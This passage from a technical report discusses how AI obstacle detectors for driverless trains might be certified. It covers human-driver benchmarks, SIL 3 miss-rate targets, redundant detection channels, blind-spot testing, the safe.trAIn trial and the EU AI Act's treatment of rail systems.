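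Whether a person can be a reference "system" is open to interpretation. The CSM-RA covers operational and organisational changes as well as technical ones, so a driver doing a defined job on a defined line seems to fall within its scope. Drivers also have a far longer service record than any machine that might replace them.

It is harder to say what level of safety the driver's record shows. Collisions on open lines are rare partly because fences, level crossings and the law keep most people off the track, and the driver prevents only a minority of the remaining collisions. A proposer whose system matched the driver's detection distances would preserve the driver's modest contribution to preventing these collisions. The system would not replace everything else the driver does, such as reacting to unplanned events when nobody has listed that as a function.

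A detector can also be better than a driver on average and worse in particular cases. It might see a person at night much earlier but ignore an overturned trailer that any driver would recognise. Whether such a detector passes the French form of the comparison, GAME ("overall at least equivalent"), depends on the wording. Delseny and colleagues describe GAME as requiring that a new system's differences from the old one neither introduce new risks nor increase existing ones. On a strict reading, missing the trailer would rule the detector out. The French decree they quote requires only that the overall level of safety be at least equivalent, so seeing people earlier at night could make up for missing the trailer.

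The CSM-RA's conditions do not settle this either. The answer matters more for software than for people because drivers differ, so one driver's blind spot affects one train at a time, while a network used across a whole fleet has the same blind spot on every train.

*Mainline Automatic Train Horn and Brake Performance Metric* (Tagiew, 2023) had already proposed a common measure for obstacle detection. It is meant to compare machines, guide the measurement of drivers and help predict how many accidents a system would have under given conditions. Regulators would need something like it before they could use drivers as a benchmark.

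### A target for missed obstacles

Explicit risk estimation has produced the clearest numerical target. Gleirscher and colleagues use a tolerable rate of one missed obstacle per ten million operating hours (10⁻⁷ per hour) for a freight train with nobody on board, on the grounds that a collision with a freight train endangers few people. This rate corresponds to SIL 3 and is numerically equal to the less strict of the CSM-RA's two design targets. ATO-RISK, a German research project on acceptance criteria for automated trains, also concluded that SIL 3 was the strictest level needed and described conditions under which a lower level might be enough.

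Alstom's engineers point out that AI models typically aim for 80–99% accuracy, far short of such rates. But accuracy is measured per image or event, and the target is per hour. Gleirscher and colleagues assume that a train meets an obstacle, or gets degraded camera images, twice a day. The target then allows about 1.2 misses per million encounters, whereas a detector that was right 99% of the time would miss 10,000.

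Gleirscher and colleagues close the gap with redundancy. Each detection module has two channels, one with a neural network and one with conventional image processing, and treats the track as blocked if either channel sees an obstacle. Three such modules work side by side, and the train brakes unless all three agree that the track is clear. They assume that each channel misses 4% of obstacles:

- One module misses an obstacle only if both of its channels do: 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016.
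- All three modules miss it with a probability of 0.0016³, or about 4 × 10⁻⁹.
- At one encounter every twelve hours, the rate is about 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, roughly 300 times better than the target.

The multiplication is valid only if the channels' mistakes are independent. Suppose one obstacle in 100,000 is of a kind that all six channels miss, perhaps because no training set included anything like it. Those obstacles alone would cause about 8 × 10⁻⁷ misses per hour, eight times the target.

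Gleirscher and colleagues would test whether the two channels are independent by identifying the pixels that led each one to its answer and checking statistically whether both rely on the same pixels. The check is sensible, but two channels can rely on different parts of an image and still both fail on a strange object. Gleirscher and colleagues also acknowledge that EN 50129 accepts redundancy only as a defence against random hardware faults, and a blind spot learned in training is a systematic failure.

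Another proposed test is meant to find blind spots in a single channel. Analysts sort the images that the network recognises as obstacles into classes, then draw random obstacle images from a large database until every class has come up. They then calculate how many more draws would very probably reveal a class that the network does not recognise, if one exists, and make those draws. If no such class appears, they conclude with a stated confidence that the network has no such gap. To rule out a blind spot covering one obstacle in 100,000 with 95% confidence, they would need about 300,000 independent images. The database would also have to contain rare obstacles as often as they occur on real lines, and nobody knows how often that is.

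A simple demonstration in service is impractical. A single train would have to run for about 3,400 years without a miss to show, with 95% confidence, that it met the target. A large fleet could share the hours, but it would first need permission to run.

The design is also limited to speeds up to 120 km/h, because Gleirscher and colleagues found no published failure probabilities for cameras on faster trains. Their calculation covers only missed obstacles, but every added channel is another source of false alarms, each of which could stop the train.

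The reference route and the explicit route lead to very different requirements. Under the reference route, a proposer that used drivers as its benchmark would have to match people who prevent perhaps an eighth of collisions. Under the explicit route, the target allows the detector about one miss in 800,000 encounters. The two figures measure different things, since a driver may see an obstacle and still be unable to stop. But the gap is so large that a proposer free to choose would have a strong reason to use the driver as its benchmark.

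### Trials since 2021

The 2021 white paper left certification as an open problem and limited its analysis to networks that stop learning before they enter service. The most thorough attempt since then was safe.trAIn, a German project that ran from January 2022 to March 2025. Sixteen partners led by Siemens designed a driverless regional train, tested it in a virtual environment and wrote a safety case, which inspection companies then assessed as an exercise. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) illustrates how finely the work had to be divided by applying its method to a single component of the train, a network that marks which pixels in a camera image belong to the track.

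TÜV NORD's *Verbundprojekt safe.trAIn* reports mixed results. The detector did not reach the required range of 600 metres, but that is more than twice the distance at which drivers in the German experiments noticed a person, so the detector was not necessarily worse than a driver. The evidence as a whole was less mature than for conventional software. TÜV NORD considered the approach suitable in principle but wanted it carried out more completely, especially the proof that the safety measures worked. Nobody had examined the training tools, although an error in them can produce a faulty network and is hard to detect afterwards.

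TÜV NORD also found that assessing such a system depends less on checking it against rules and more on experts' individual judgement. Assessors then lose the shared checklist, which is part of what makes a code useful to them.

In September 2025 Röhrig knew of no obstacle detection system that fully took over the driver's role. *AutomatedTrain* (Knitter, Hey and colleagues, 2025) describes a later German project with a narrower aim, which is for a train to run without a driver to the place where its service begins and react to obstacles on the way. The system is a concept and has not been approved.

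### The AI Act and rail approval

The AI Act leaves most of this to rail law. As adopted in 2024, it does not apply its requirements for high-risk systems directly to AI used as a safety component in products under the directive on rail interoperability, under which authorities approve vehicles. Instead, it amends that directive so that the Commission must take those requirements into account when it writes the relevant rail rules. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues write that many railway applications fall into the high-risk category and face strict duties on transparency, traceability and human oversight. Manufacturers of safety components for trains would take on those duties through future rail legislation.

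Rail law also has a procedure for products that its technical specifications did not foresee. As Delseny and colleagues describe it, the manufacturer lists where its "innovative solution" departs from the specifications and submits the list to the Commission, which may consult the EU's rail agency. If the Commission approves, experts develop new requirements and a new evaluation method, which later become part of the specifications. If it refuses, the manufacturer may not use the solution. A successful application would therefore create rules that also apply to other manufacturers, and could eventually supply the missing code of practice. The application would still need evidence that the detector works.

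### One function and a bounded environment

All the figures in this debate depend on the detector having one function, recognising obstacles. Engineers can therefore define a miss, estimate how often a train meets an obstacle and measure how well people do the same job. A frontier model has no short list of functions, and whether an answer is a failure can depend on who asked.

The bounded environment also helps because a train can brake when its cameras disagree or fog hides the track, and a stationary train is usually safe. A language model can refuse to answer, but it must first recognise the request as dangerous, and refusing every doubtful request would make it useless to many legitimate users.

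Obstacles also do not adapt, unlike people who misuse a model. Rail is not entirely free of this problem, because researchers have used small, deliberate changes to an image to fool networks that recognise railway signals.
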